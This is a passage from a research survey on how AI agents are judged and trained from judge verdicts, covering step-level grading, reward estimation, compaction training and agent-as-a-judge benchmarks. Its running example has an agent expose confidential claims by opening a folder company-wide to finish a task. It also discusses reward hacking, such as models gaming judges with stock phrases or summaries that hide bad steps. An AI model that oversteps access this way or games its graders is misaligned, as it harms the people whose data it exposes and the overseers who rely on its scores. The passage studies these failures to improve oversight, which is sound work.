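The main scores avoid the judge's weakest answers because they use its completion labels and human decisions about which subgoals were feasible. But the analysis of where agents fail depends on the judge's progress labels. By those labels, 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks advanced a subgoal, compared with 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The judge's errors probably don't explain a gap that wide, but they might explain a difference of two or three points.

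Partial credit can also change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal on 77.7% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol completed 93.1% of subgoals, compared with 86.7% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 finished more tasks but left more undone when it failed. A user who needs finished work would prefer Opus 4.8, while someone who can take over halfway might prefer Sol.

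None of the four questions covers whether a step was allowed. An annotator could correctly label step 47 as targeting a feasible subgoal (entering the claims) and making progress on it, and the labels would not show that the step exposed the files. The labels do show where an agent got stuck or wasted effort, such as a 59-step stretch in which Claude Opus 5 made no progress on a task it eventually completed. A subgoal also counts as complete if any step completed it, so an agent that finished a spreadsheet and later deleted it could still get credit.

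### With and without hindsight

The OSWorld-Pro judge reads the whole run at once, including what happened after each step. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) instead uses open models to grade customer-support and data-analysis agents one step at a time, without showing them later events or their own earlier verdicts. For each step, the judge receives the tools and conversation the agent had at that point, plus the agent's next move. It then decides whether the move contains an error and explains why.

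Three experienced data scientists reviewed the 1,131 errors that the judges reported, with access to the whole of each run. They marked each report as right, as right about the location but wrong about the reason, or as a false alarm. The paper's headline result is that the strongest judge agreed with them about 88% of the time on location and 65% on reasoning. The rates from the pooled counts are slightly lower. Qwen3, a 235-billion-parameter model, named a real error in 87% of its reports and explained it correctly in 60%. GPT-OSS-120B, with high reasoning effort, got 84% and 58% but located far more real errors, 362 against 216.

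A quarter of the errors that the judges reported were false alarms. In one, a judge objected to a reasonable intermediate step in a coding task before the agent had reached the later work. Unlike the judge, the reviewers could see where the step led. But they were also people with years of experience that the judges lacked, so the study doesn't show how much hindsight helped. A direct test would give the same judge the same step with and without the rest of the run. The reviewers also didn't look for errors that all the judges had missed, so the results measure how often reported errors are real, not how many errors the judges miss.

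Whether a judge should have hindsight depends on the question. Without it, a judge can assess whether the agent made a sensible choice given what it knew, and could even stop a bad action before it happens. With hindsight, a judge can see that the agent never restored the folder's settings, but it may also blame a sound decision for an unlucky result. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches. Its method, TRACE, records each tool the agent used, with its input and output. To look for invented facts, a model compares the agent's reasoning at each step only with the evidence collected before it. To measure efficiency, the model waits for the final answer, then divides the number of pieces of evidence the answer needed by the total collected. An agent that needed seven of the ten pieces it collected has an efficiency of 0.7.

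### Finding the step that sank the run

When a run has failed, a developer often wants to know which step to fix. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical failure step as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. Annotators read 170 failed runs and marked every failure, including those the agent repaired, then picked the critical one. In the expense run, the typing error at step 12 is a failure, but the agent corrected it at step 30, so the critical failure would be step 47.

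AgentRx writes checks that a correct run should satisfy, using the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run itself. In one case an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and AgentRx wrote a check that recounted them from the shop's data. Software or a model applies the checks to each step and logs violations with evidence. A final judge reads the run and this log and names the critical step. The table compares how often this judge and a judge without the log named exactly the right step.

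| Source of the failed runs | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer support (τ-bench) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper reports the best of several set-ups for each source, which makes AgentRx look somewhat better. It still missed the exact step in more than half of the longer runs. One typical mistake was to name a later symptom instead of the cause. In one run, the agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned around it, but a safety block logged at step 51, long after the cause, drew the judge's attention.

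Barke and colleagues also compared checks written at each step, using only the run so far, with checks written once from the full record. They conclude that the step-by-step checks are consistently better. When the judge received the log and no other help, the step-by-step checks had a clear lead on the mixed tasks (61.5% against 47.4%), but the two versions were within two points on the other three sources. The final judge had the whole run in both versions, so the comparison tests how hindsight affects writing the checks, not the final judgment.

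Some failed runs may not have a single critical step. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that several runs in its test data had more than one plausible failure point. It also reports that a strong model often chose a verification or submission step that came after the annotated step in the same chain of failures. That answer counts as wrong, though it might still lead a developer to the cause.

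### The case for each side

Uesato and colleagues suggest grading the outcome when it can be measured reliably and completely, and the process otherwise. Final-state checks take few resources to run, and people tend to agree on the results. Among Rosset and colleagues' annotators, kappa was 0.57 for whether the user's goal was met but only 0.45 for whether the agent had worked well. The difference may come more from the vagueness of the second question than from looking at steps, since two people agreed far more closely on the narrower questions in OSWorld-Pro.

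Outcome checks can be wrong as well. Pisupati and colleagues found a data-analysis task in which the agent computed the right average prices and rounded them to two decimal places. The agent failed because the benchmark's reference file had unrounded numbers, even though the instruction didn't mention rounding.

Final-state grading misses side effects mainly when it checks only part of the state. τ-bench compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave, so an extra order would count against the agent. This works in a small simulated shop where the designers know every record. On a real computer, comparing the entire state would pick up thousands of harmless changes.

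The usual argument for grading each step is that it allows partial credit. A final-state check gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the ninth subgoal as to one that fails at the first, which makes it hard to see whether a new version has improved. The drawback is that someone must define the steps in advance. Kim and colleagues observed that an existing benchmark supplied only one reference route per task, so comparing an agent with the reference penalized other valid routes. Subgoals allow more freedom but still restrict the route. Each subgoal in OSWorld-Pro names an application, so an agent that built the spreadsheet with a script instead of the office program might do the job and still lose the credit.

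Process grades are harder to game under some conditions. Uesato and colleagues argue that an agent has no reason to manipulate its users if people grade each action on its own merits, because a later change in users' opinions doesn't raise the grade for the earlier action. An agent trained on overall satisfaction would have a reason to manipulate them.

That protection weakens when a model gives the grades. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a learned step judge's scores can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such judges are as easy to game as the outcome judges they replace. It also describes a difficulty specific to agents. It is often unclear whether a single click is correct, while a line of algebra is usually easy to check, so researchers estimate a click's correctness from how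 runs turn out.

The usual way to grade a step without expensive human labels, as *MM-PRM* (2025) describes it for mathematics, is to continue from that step many times and count how often the attempts succeed. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) used eight continuations per step for one of the scoring models it compared. The resulting step grades contain only outcome information. Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts finish the expense report from step 46, where the file won't open, and 7 of 8 finish it from step 47, where the folder is public. If the final check ignores the sharing settings, step 47 raises the estimated chance of success from 25% to 88% and gets one of the highest grades in the run, even though it exposed the claims.

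## Turning a verdict into a training reward

Estimating a grade for every step takes many extra attempts, so developers often train agents on one score for the whole run. Reinforcement learning makes actions in high-scoring runs more likely and actions in low-scoring runs less likely. What the agent learns depends on which steps get credit and how often the score is right.

### One score for every step

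In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times and the software compares the scores. If run i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one. Suppose the agent attempts the expense task eight times and a judge passes two of the runs. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passed run has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed run −0.58. If one of the passed runs opened the claims folder to the whole company at step 47, that step gets the same +1.73 as the step that attached the PDF.

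The method relies on averages. If a useless step is equally common in passed and failed runs, its updates roughly cancel out over many runs. With hundreds of steps and only a few runs per task, though, many steps get credit or blame by coincidence. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observe in *What and When to Distill* that a typical run in ALFWorld, a simulated household, has a dozen actions, only two or three of which change anything important. Working out which steps mattered is called credit assignment, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it as the core bottleneck in training language models this way, which grows with the complexity of the run.

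Training on more runs would not remove the credit that step 47 receives. If opening the folder helps the agent finish and the judge doesn't detect it, the step is more common in passed runs than in failed ones, so training keeps reinforcing it.

### Runs that outgrow the agent's context

Training gets more complicated when the agent compacts its context during a long run. Suppose the expense agent replaces its older context with a summary after step 40 and again after step 80. At step 47, it can see the first summary and the most recent steps, but not step 12. Training requires the probability of each action given what the agent could see at the time, so the software splits the run into segments, each with its own visible history. This run has five segments, three for the stretches of work and two for the summaries.

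Splitting a run into segments can distort the training. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains search agents, warns that averaging within each segment and then adding the averages gives more weight to each token in a short segment and to runs with more segments. *Traverse* (2026) notes that the final segment gets a less noisy signal than earlier ones because it is closest to the reward. *AutoCompact* (2026) lets a coding agent decide when to compact and assigns the run's single advantage to every segment, so a good summary and a careless edit in the same run get the same credit.

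### Training the work and the summaries together

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, train coding agents to work and to summarize at the same time:

1. The agent works until less than 10,240 tokens of its context budget remain. The budget is 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, depending on the model.
2. The software asks for a summary, and the agent writes one that should preserve the goal, the results so far, any errors and the next steps.
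3. The agent continues from the system prompt, the summary and its last two steps in full. It can compact up to three times in a run.
4. A check of the finished work gives the final reward, which every segment shares. The summaries get no grade of their own.
5. Training updates the model on both the work and the summaries.

After step 3, the agent sees the user's instruction only through the summary. If the first summary of the expense run left out the restriction to finance, the agent would no longer know about it at step 47. Summaries also affect how many ordinary tasks the agent solves. When the researchers changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the same working agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

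To avoid the weighting problem, CompactionRL averages over tokens instead of segments:

L = −(1/|M|) Σ_((s,i)∈M) ℓ_(s,i)

M is the set of all tokens the agents wrote in a training batch, and ℓ_(s,i) is the training objective for token i of segment s. If each stretch of work in the expense run has 10,000 tokens and each summary has 1,000, the summaries make up 2,000 of the 32,000 tokens, or about 6%. Averaging within each of the five segments and then across them would give the summaries 40% of the weight, with each summary token counting ten times as much as a work token.

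The second correction concerns credit over time. CompactionRL uses PPO (proximal policy optimization) with a second model, the critic, that predicts the eventual reward from any point in the run. Let V(x_(s,i)) be its prediction just before token i of segment s, and r_(s,i) the reward at that token, which is zero until the segment ends. Each token then brings a surprise, δ:

δ_(s,i) = r_(s,i) + γV(x_(s,i+1)) − V(x_(s,i))

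The advantage of a token adds up the surprises from there to the end of its segment, which has n_s tokens:

A_loc(s,i) = Σ_(ℓ=0 to n_s−i) (γλ)^ℓ δ_(s,i+ℓ)

The constants γ and λ control how quickly credit fades with distance. Because every segment ends with the shared reward, the last action before the first compaction would seem as close to the outcome as the last action of the whole run. CompactionRL therefore scales the advantage down:

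Â(s,i) = (γλ)^N(>s) × A_loc(s,i)

N(>s) is the number of tokens the agent wrote after segment s. In the expense run, 22,000 such tokens follow the first stretch of work. With γλ = 0.99995, the factor is about 0.33, so actions in that stretch get about a third of the credit they would otherwise get.

This is an approximation. An exact calculation would pass estimates back from each segment to the one before it, which would prevent the software from processing segments in parallel. The approximation also gives nearby signals too little weight. If the critic's prediction drops sharply when the agent mistypes a claim at step 12, an exact calculation would count the full drop against the mistake, but the approximation counts only a third of it.

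CompactionRL trains GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that had first learned from a stronger model's runs. Compared with the same model compacting its context without this training, the trained model scored 6.6 points higher on 200 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks, reaching 66.4%, and 4.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, reaching 26.2%. The table shows how much each part contributed, with compaction on in every test.

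| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified sample | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| CompactionRL, summaries not trained | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL, no token-level averaging | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL, no correction across segments | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

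Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.7 points of the 6.6-point gain and 2.3 points of the 4.9-point gain. Without token-level averaging, almost all of the gain disappears. Repeated evaluations of the same model varied by up to about three points, so the smaller differences between rows may be chance. Li, Hou and colleagues nevertheless report the recipe's use in training GLM-5.2, and *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes another model trained the same way.

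Summaries became longer and more detailed during training. The reward depended on the finished work, so a summary could raise it only by helping the agent continue. If the reward were instead the verdict of a judge that read the summaries, a summary could also raise it by leaving out a bad step, which would be deceptive inflation (making the run look better than it was).

### A signal for each summary

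In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) argue that the final reward is weak evidence of any one summary's quality. The agent may recover from a poor summary, or fail for an unrelated reason after a good one, and later compactions make a summary's effect even harder to isolate. The paper proposes judging a summary by whether the agent behaves as it would have with its full history.

Let h be the agent's context just before compaction and h̃ the shorter context afterwards. For each token the agent writes after compaction, RECAP computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's probabilities given h̃ and its probabilities given h. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. Its sum over the tokens before the next compaction is the summary's distortion, D. Suppose a summary of the expense run omits the claims already entered, and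 the agent reopens the first one. With its full history, it would almost certainly have moved on to a new claim, so D is large.

RECAP trains the agent on this comparison in two ways. The summary gets −D as an extra reward. Each later token also gets a signal of its own:

A_SD = log(π(token | h) / π(token | h̃))

Here π is the agent's probability of writing the token. The signal is negative when the full history makes the token less likely, as with reopening the first claim. RECAP multiplies both signals by a small weight and adds them to the advantage from the task reward. This needs no additional runs.

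Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens. Compared with training on the task reward alone, RECAP raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, and from 46.8% to 51.1% on the full SWE-bench Verified. Models trained and tested with a 128,000-token context and no compaction reached 63.8% and 55.5%.

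The separate results only partly support the objection. Adding the summary reward alone changed accuracy by −1.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus and +1.1 on SWE-bench Verified. Adding only the signal for later tokens raised accuracy by 2.1 and 0.3 points, and adding both raised it by 4.6 and 4.3. So a better signal for summaries was not enough unless the agent also learned to work from them. The gain on software tasks also depended on the weight. Of the four weights tried, two scored 46.3% and 46.5%, slightly below training without RECAP. The weight was chosen on separate validation problems, so the reported gain is fair, but it may be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

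After the first compaction, h already contains the earlier summary, so RECAP's comparison for the next summary can't detect details that the earlier one lost. Matching the agent's earlier behaviour also preserves bad behaviour. If an agent would open the folder when it has its full history, it scores well by opening it after compaction, and only the task reward can discourage this.

### Training on a judge's diagnosis

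A judge that has read the run can identify which step went wrong as well as give a verdict. Li, Lyu and colleagues use this hindsight in selective environment-reweighted learning (SERL). The reward still determines whether training makes an action more or less likely, and the hindsight mainly changes by how much.

During training, a copy of the agent, called the teacher, sees the hindsight and calculates how likely it would have been to take the same action. The difference is

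Δ = log π_teacher(token | history, hindsight) − log π(token | history)

SERL multiplies the token's advantage by roughly exp(Δ) in a run with a positive advantage and by exp(−Δ) in a run with a negative one, within fixed limits. Suppose the agent gave an action a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.3. Before the limits apply, the action gets 1.5 times the usual credit in a good run and two-thirds of the usual blame in a bad one. The adjustment applies only to the action's text and fades as training continues. SERL also trains the agent a little to imitate the teacher's actions, so a mistaken diagnosis can still push it toward the wrong actions.

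The hindsight can be the environment's response to each action, the rest of the run, or a short diagnosis that a judge writes after reading it. Li, Lyu and colleagues compared these three on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The diagnoses came from Kimi-K2.6, which can read 256,000 tokens at once, and Qwen2.5-7B, which they limited to 32,000.

| Hindsight given to the teacher | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
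|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Environment's immediate response | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 diagnosis | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 diagnosis, with a successful run to compare | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B diagnosis | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B diagnosis, with a successful run to compare | 76.7% | 68.8% |

Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest that the smaller judge did badly on WebShop because the long web pages in its runs may not fit into 32,000 tokens. But ALFWorld's observations are short, and the gap between the two judges is about as wide there. Without the comparison run, the gap is 10.3 points on ALFWorld and 8.9 on WebShop. Kimi-K2.6 is a much stronger model, so general ability could explain both gaps. Repeating the test with Kimi-K2.6 limited to 32,000 tokens would distinguish between the two explanations.

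The environment's immediate response, which takes no extra computation, worked better than Kimi-K2.6's diagnosis alone on both tasks. That may not hold for the expense run, where the environment responds to step 47 only by opening the file. A diagnosis could point out that the step exposed the claims, if the judge had seen it.

### What judge errors do to training data

When developers filter training data with a judge, some failed runs get through. Let p be the share of runs that truly succeed. The share of real successes among the passed runs is

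p(1 − FNR) / (p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If p is 10%, then 100 of every 1,000 runs are successes. The table uses the rates that Rosset and colleagues measured for the WebVoyager judge, running on GPT-4o, and for their own Universal Verifier.

| Judge and labelled set | FPR | FNR | Successes passed | Failures passed | Real successes in the training set |
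|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, 140 runs | 45% | 24% | 76 | 405 | 16% |
| Universal Verifier, 140 runs | 1% | 32% | 68 | 9 | 88% |
| WebVoyager judge, 106 runs | 60% | 12% | 88 | 540 | 14% |
| Universal Verifier, 106 runs | 8% | 31% | 69 | 72 | 49% |

When successes are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the false negative rate. The Universal Verifier rejects more good runs than the WebVoyager judge, but on the 140 runs it yields a training set with 88% real successes, compared with 16% for the WebVoyager judge.

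The 88% figure is uncertain because it depends on rates from one dataset of 140 runs, which the verifier's designer had also used to improve the verifier. On the other dataset, the figure falls to 49%. The published accuracy implies that only about 60 of the 140 runs were failures, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to less than one run. If the true false positive rate were 3%, the 88% would fall to 72%.

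The judge's error rates can also change as the agent trains. If they stay the same, a better agent makes the filtered data cleaner because it produces more real successes. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes a model that checked answers without a reference and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. An agent that trains against a judge may also learn what makes the judge pass a bad run.

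A judge's verdicts can do less damage as rewards than as a filter if its errors are random. A false pass raises the average reward, which GRPO subtracts. What remains is the real difference between good and bad runs multiplied by

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge and 0.67 for the Universal Verifier on the 140 runs. In theory, the agent learns more slowly with a lower J but still in the right direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this by adding random errors to a coding model's rewards. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 30%, the model's best score was 0.875, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%. Each setting had only one or two training runs.

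Errors that an agent can cause on purpose are much more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a reward that wrongly accepted any answer containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a model learned that its judge approved text that looked like the start of an argument, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A judge that sees only the last 20 steps of the expense run makes this kind of error about step 47. It will pass every run that opens the folder and then finishes neatly, and the agent can do that every time.

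Knowing the error rates doesn't solve this. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained desktop agents on verdicts from a model that saw only the final screenshot. They measured its error rates on separate tasks and corrected each verdict r̃ to

r̂ = (r̃ − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With the WebVoyager judge's error rates, the correction turns a pass into a reward of 1.77 and a fail into −1.45, so failed runs average 0 and successful runs average 1. Across three desktop benchmarks, training on corrected rewards raised success by 12.6 points over the untrained agent and by 5.1 points over training on the uncorrected verdicts. However, a wrongly passed run still receives the same 1.77 as a correctly passed one.

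### Tests and judges as rewards

Tests can also give wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi find that programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. On one set of mathematics problems, such a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Unit tests for software tend to err by accepting bad work. In one audit, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

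*AgentProofBench* (2026) compares two ways of checking web tasks: programs written by a model, and a model that judges the result directly. Both were given the same states from before and after the agent's work. The programs accepted 3.5% of failed states and 77.8% of successful ones, while the judge accepted 31.7% and 98.6%. If a tenth of the runs succeed, a training set of accepted runs would contain 71% real successes with the programs and 26% with the judge. The sample is small, with 36 successful states and 99 failed ones.

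Programs that check only the final state miss violations that leave no trace in it, and many desktop tasks have no ready-made test. For tasks that need a judge, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes several ways to make a judge's verdict safer to use as a reward. One is to ask the judge several times and pass a run only if every answer is a pass. If the WebVoyager judge's errors were independent, asking three times would reduce its false positive rate from 45% to 9%, but would reject 56% of good runs instead of 24%.

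Three readings of the same last 20 steps all lack step 47, so the errors this causes are not independent. Using different models helps less than the number of models suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. The judge can also be retrained on the agent's latest runs, but the GUI survey lists keeping a judge reliable through long training as an open problem.

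Direct evidence on long runs is scarce. CompactionRL and RECAP scored their coding agents with tests, and RECAP used a model to compare research answers with a reference. Gupta and Joshi found audits of reward errors in long agent tasks but no studies of training with them. Sumyk and Kosovan come close to providing direct evidence, but they don't report results by run length. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a judge that filters data, people could also relabel a sample of passed runs at both points to check directly whether the share of real successes had fallen.

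## Agent-as-a-judge: searching the record and testing the environment

In an agent-as-a-judge system, the judge gathers evidence itself by opening part of the record or querying the software that the agent used. It uses each result to choose its next check. Unlike asking a judge three times or correcting its rewards for known error rates, this can show the judge more of the run.

### What makes a judge agentic

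A direct judge receives a fixed view in one request and returns a verdict. You and colleagues describe an agentic judge as a loop. The judge has a state z_k, which contains the material it started with and everything it has found so far. It takes an action b_k, receives an observation o_k and updates its state:

b_k ~ π_J(· | z_k)

o_k = Ω(b_k)

z_(k+1) = u(z_k, b_k, o_k)

ŷ = v(z_K)

Here π_J is the judge's rule for choosing actions, and Ω is whatever responds to them, such as a file system, a database or another model. The function u adds the result to the state, and v turns the final state into a verdict. The developer can fix the number of actions, K, or let the judge decide when to stop.

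For the expense run, z_0 might contain the instruction and the last screenshot. The judge searches the list of actions for "share" (b_0), the search returns step 47 (o_0), and the judge opens the screenshot from that step (b_1). A direct judge has to decide from z_0 alone.

Several direct judges voting do not meet the survey's definition, which requires at least one action that obtains evidence, checks a specific point, or reassesses a judgment using the results of another check. If three models each read the last 20 steps and the majority decides, all three judge from the same z_0 and none uses another's verdict. A debate in which one model reads and challenges another's reasons does qualify. But if none of the models has step 47, a debate won't recover it, so a judge can be agentic in this sense and still have no more evidence than a direct judge.

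The definition also covers judges that follow a fixed sequence of checks. The Universal Verifier from Rosset et al. probably qualifies, because it examines screenshots for each criterion and then rescores the rubric using what it found. You et al. distinguish checks that the developer prescribes, checks that the judge plans from the task before it starts, and checks that it revises as results come in. Revising checks should help most on long runs, where one finding, like the permissions error at step 46, shows where to look next.

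### Evidence inside and outside the record

Unlike a direct judge, an agentic judge may be able to search the record and test the environment. Searching recovers evidence that truncation, selection or a summary would have removed, and testing supplies evidence that the record never contained. Variants of the expense run show why a judge may need both.

| What happened | Searching the record | Testing the environment afterwards |
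|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the folder to the company and left it open | Reveals the change at step 47 | Reveals the current settings |
| The agent opened the folder and restored the settings at step 99 | Reveals both changes | Reveals nothing, unless the system logs changes to sharing |
| The PDF contains an outdated total | Reveals nothing | Reveals the total in the PDF |
| Someone outside finance copied the claims while the folder was open | Reveals nothing | Reveals it only if the system logs who opened the files |

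### One judgment, call by call

Suppose a judge has the instruction, a searchable list of actions with button labels, and tools for opening any screenshot, reading files, checking the folder's settings and reading sent mail. It divides the instruction into four requirements, covering the amounts, the PDF, the email and access to the claims. All four start unresolved.

| Call | Result | What the judge concludes |
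|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the last screenshot | A notice that the email was sent | The email probably went out |
| 2. Search the actions for "share", "access" and "permission" | An error at step 46 and a click on "Everyone at the company" at step 47 | Access needs checking |
| 3. Open the screenshots from steps 46 and 47 | The error, then the new sharing setting | The agent made the change itself |
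| 4. Query the folder's current settings | Everyone at the company has access | The access requirement is violated |
| 5. Read the sent email | It went to the finance team with one attachment | The email requirement is met |
| 6. Read the attachment | A total of $41,300 | The total needs checking |
| 7. Add up the approved claims and read the workbook | $42,100 in both | The workbook is right and the PDF is wrong |

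Calls 1 to 3 search the record, and calls 4 to 7 test the environment. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the judge could stop after call 4, since one violated requirement is enough to fail the run. The remaining calls matter if a developer wants a score or a list of faults. If call 4 had returned "Finance team only", a careful judge would search the record again, find that the agent restored the settings at step 99, and still fail the run because the folder had been open for 52 steps.

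Call 2 is the weak point because its search finds nothing at step 47 if the agent's software logs screen coordinates instead of button labels. The judge can still reach the right verdict through call 4, because the instruction mentions access and the judge can check the settings without knowing when they changed. In the variant where the agent restores the settings, the judge would need to find the right screenshots some other way.

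### The original proposal

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed the approach for assessing agents that write software. Its benchmark, DevAI, has 55 AI development tasks, such as writing a script that hides a word in generated images. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, and many depend on earlier ones. Three open-source coding systems, all running on GPT-4o, attempted each task with a 30-minute limit. Three experts then checked the requirements separately and debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

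The agentic judge maps the project's files, finds and reads the file that a requirement refers to, retrieves relevant passages from the record of the run, and asks a model whether the requirement is met. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts' consensus. Some judges also received a record of the run, which the researchers had collected by hand.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
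|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge, no record | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Direct judge, with record | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agentic judge, no record | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agentic judge, with record | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Single expert, average of three | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |

The direct judge agreed with the experts 84.2% of the time on MetaGPT, but a judge that rejected every requirement would have agreed 78% of the time, because MetaGPT met only 22% of its requirements. The agentic judge did well on all three systems. It agreed with the consensus about as often as a single expert did, even though the comparison favoured the experts, who had helped to form that consensus.

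Most of the agentic judge's advantage came from reading the finished files. Adding the record raised its agreement by three or four points for two systems and made no difference for OpenHands. Letting the judge locate the right file helped more, raising agreement on OpenHands from 82.2% to 90.4%. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but dropped it because one mistake led to others. They also tried a planning component, which was unstable.

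The experts spent 86.5 hours on the work, which would cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour. The agentic judge took about two hours and cost $30.58, or roughly 2% of the time and money. Experts in AI earn more than $15 an hour, so the real cost saving would be larger. The direct judge cost almost as much, $29.63, but finished in 11 minutes. The projects had only hundreds of lines of code, so this is weak evidence about long runs.

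### Giving the same model tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison with 516 runs on 155 tasks. The tasks involve web research, changes to files and databases, and edits to office documents. Judges with tools could browse the web or work in a restored copy of the environment as the agent left it.

The main measure is F1, which combines the share of passed runs that succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge passed. F1 doesn't count failures that the judge correctly rejected. On a set where half the runs succeed, a judge that passes everything scores 67 out of 100. Shi and colleagues tested two models on the full benchmark with and without tools, and both scored below 67 without tools. The error rates below are averages over the benchmark's seven parts.

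| Judge | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no tools | 59.0 | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini, with tools | 72.4 | 26% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | 64.5 | 38% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools | 77.3 | 34% | 15% |

Tools raised F1 by about 13 points for both models. They mainly helped DeepSeek recognise successes, and it still passed a third of the failed runs. If a tenth of an agent's runs succeed, tools raise the share of real successes among the runs DeepSeek passes only from about 16% to 21%. The benefit also varied by task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on slide editing but less than 2 on databases.

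Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini scored with them. Shi and colleagues could not afford to test every model with tools, so we don't know how much Gemini 3 Pro would have gained. They tested four more models with tools on three parts of the benchmark, and scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks.

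One published judgment combines evidence from the record and the restored environment. The user had asked the agent to move an image to the right side of slide 2. The judge opened the last recorded step, clicked the image in the restored application, opened steps 1 and 3, and clicked twice more. It found that the image had moved from horizontal position 364 to 930, on a slide whose centre was at about 834, and passed the run. The last recorded step already contained the final position, so the clicks only confirmed it.

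Most errors came after the judge had found its evidence. On file tasks, Shi and colleagues attribute 56% of DeepSeek's wrong verdicts to misreading a tool's output and 37% to bad reasoning from correct evidence. In one case, the agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge found seven pairs of duplicates and saw that the agent had left one file of each pair behind. It considered the correct interpretation but decided that the agent's was defensible. Letting GPT-5-mini reason for longer did not reliably raise its score, which was 72.4 at the low setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

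### Searching long recordings

AgentHorizon, the benchmark from Lù and colleagues, tests record search separately from environment testing, because the judges have the screenshots and action list but no access to the computer. Its runs are also much longer.

Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in a requirement affecting success, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording matched with its own instruction is a candidate success. Swapping the instructions turns both recordings into failures that still look like competent work. In one swapped pair, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the annotator draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it without a problem. For the expense task, the second instruction might have allowed the whole company to read the claims. A recording of someone opening the folder to everyone would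 then succeed under one instruction and fail under the other.

After review, the benchmark had 1,373 pairs of instructions and recordings, with 523 successes and 850 failures. The contractor reported about seven hours of work per recording. Lù and colleagues set aside a small development set and had three open models each judge every remaining pair eight times. They put the 528 pairs that received 18 or fewer correct verdicts out of 24 into a harder set. The table shows results on that set for five of the eight models they tested both with and without tools.

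| Model | Balanced accuracy, no tools | Balanced accuracy, with tools | False positive rate, no tools → tools | False negative rate, no tools → tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 19% → 10% | 44% → 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 15% → 10% | 30% → 34% |
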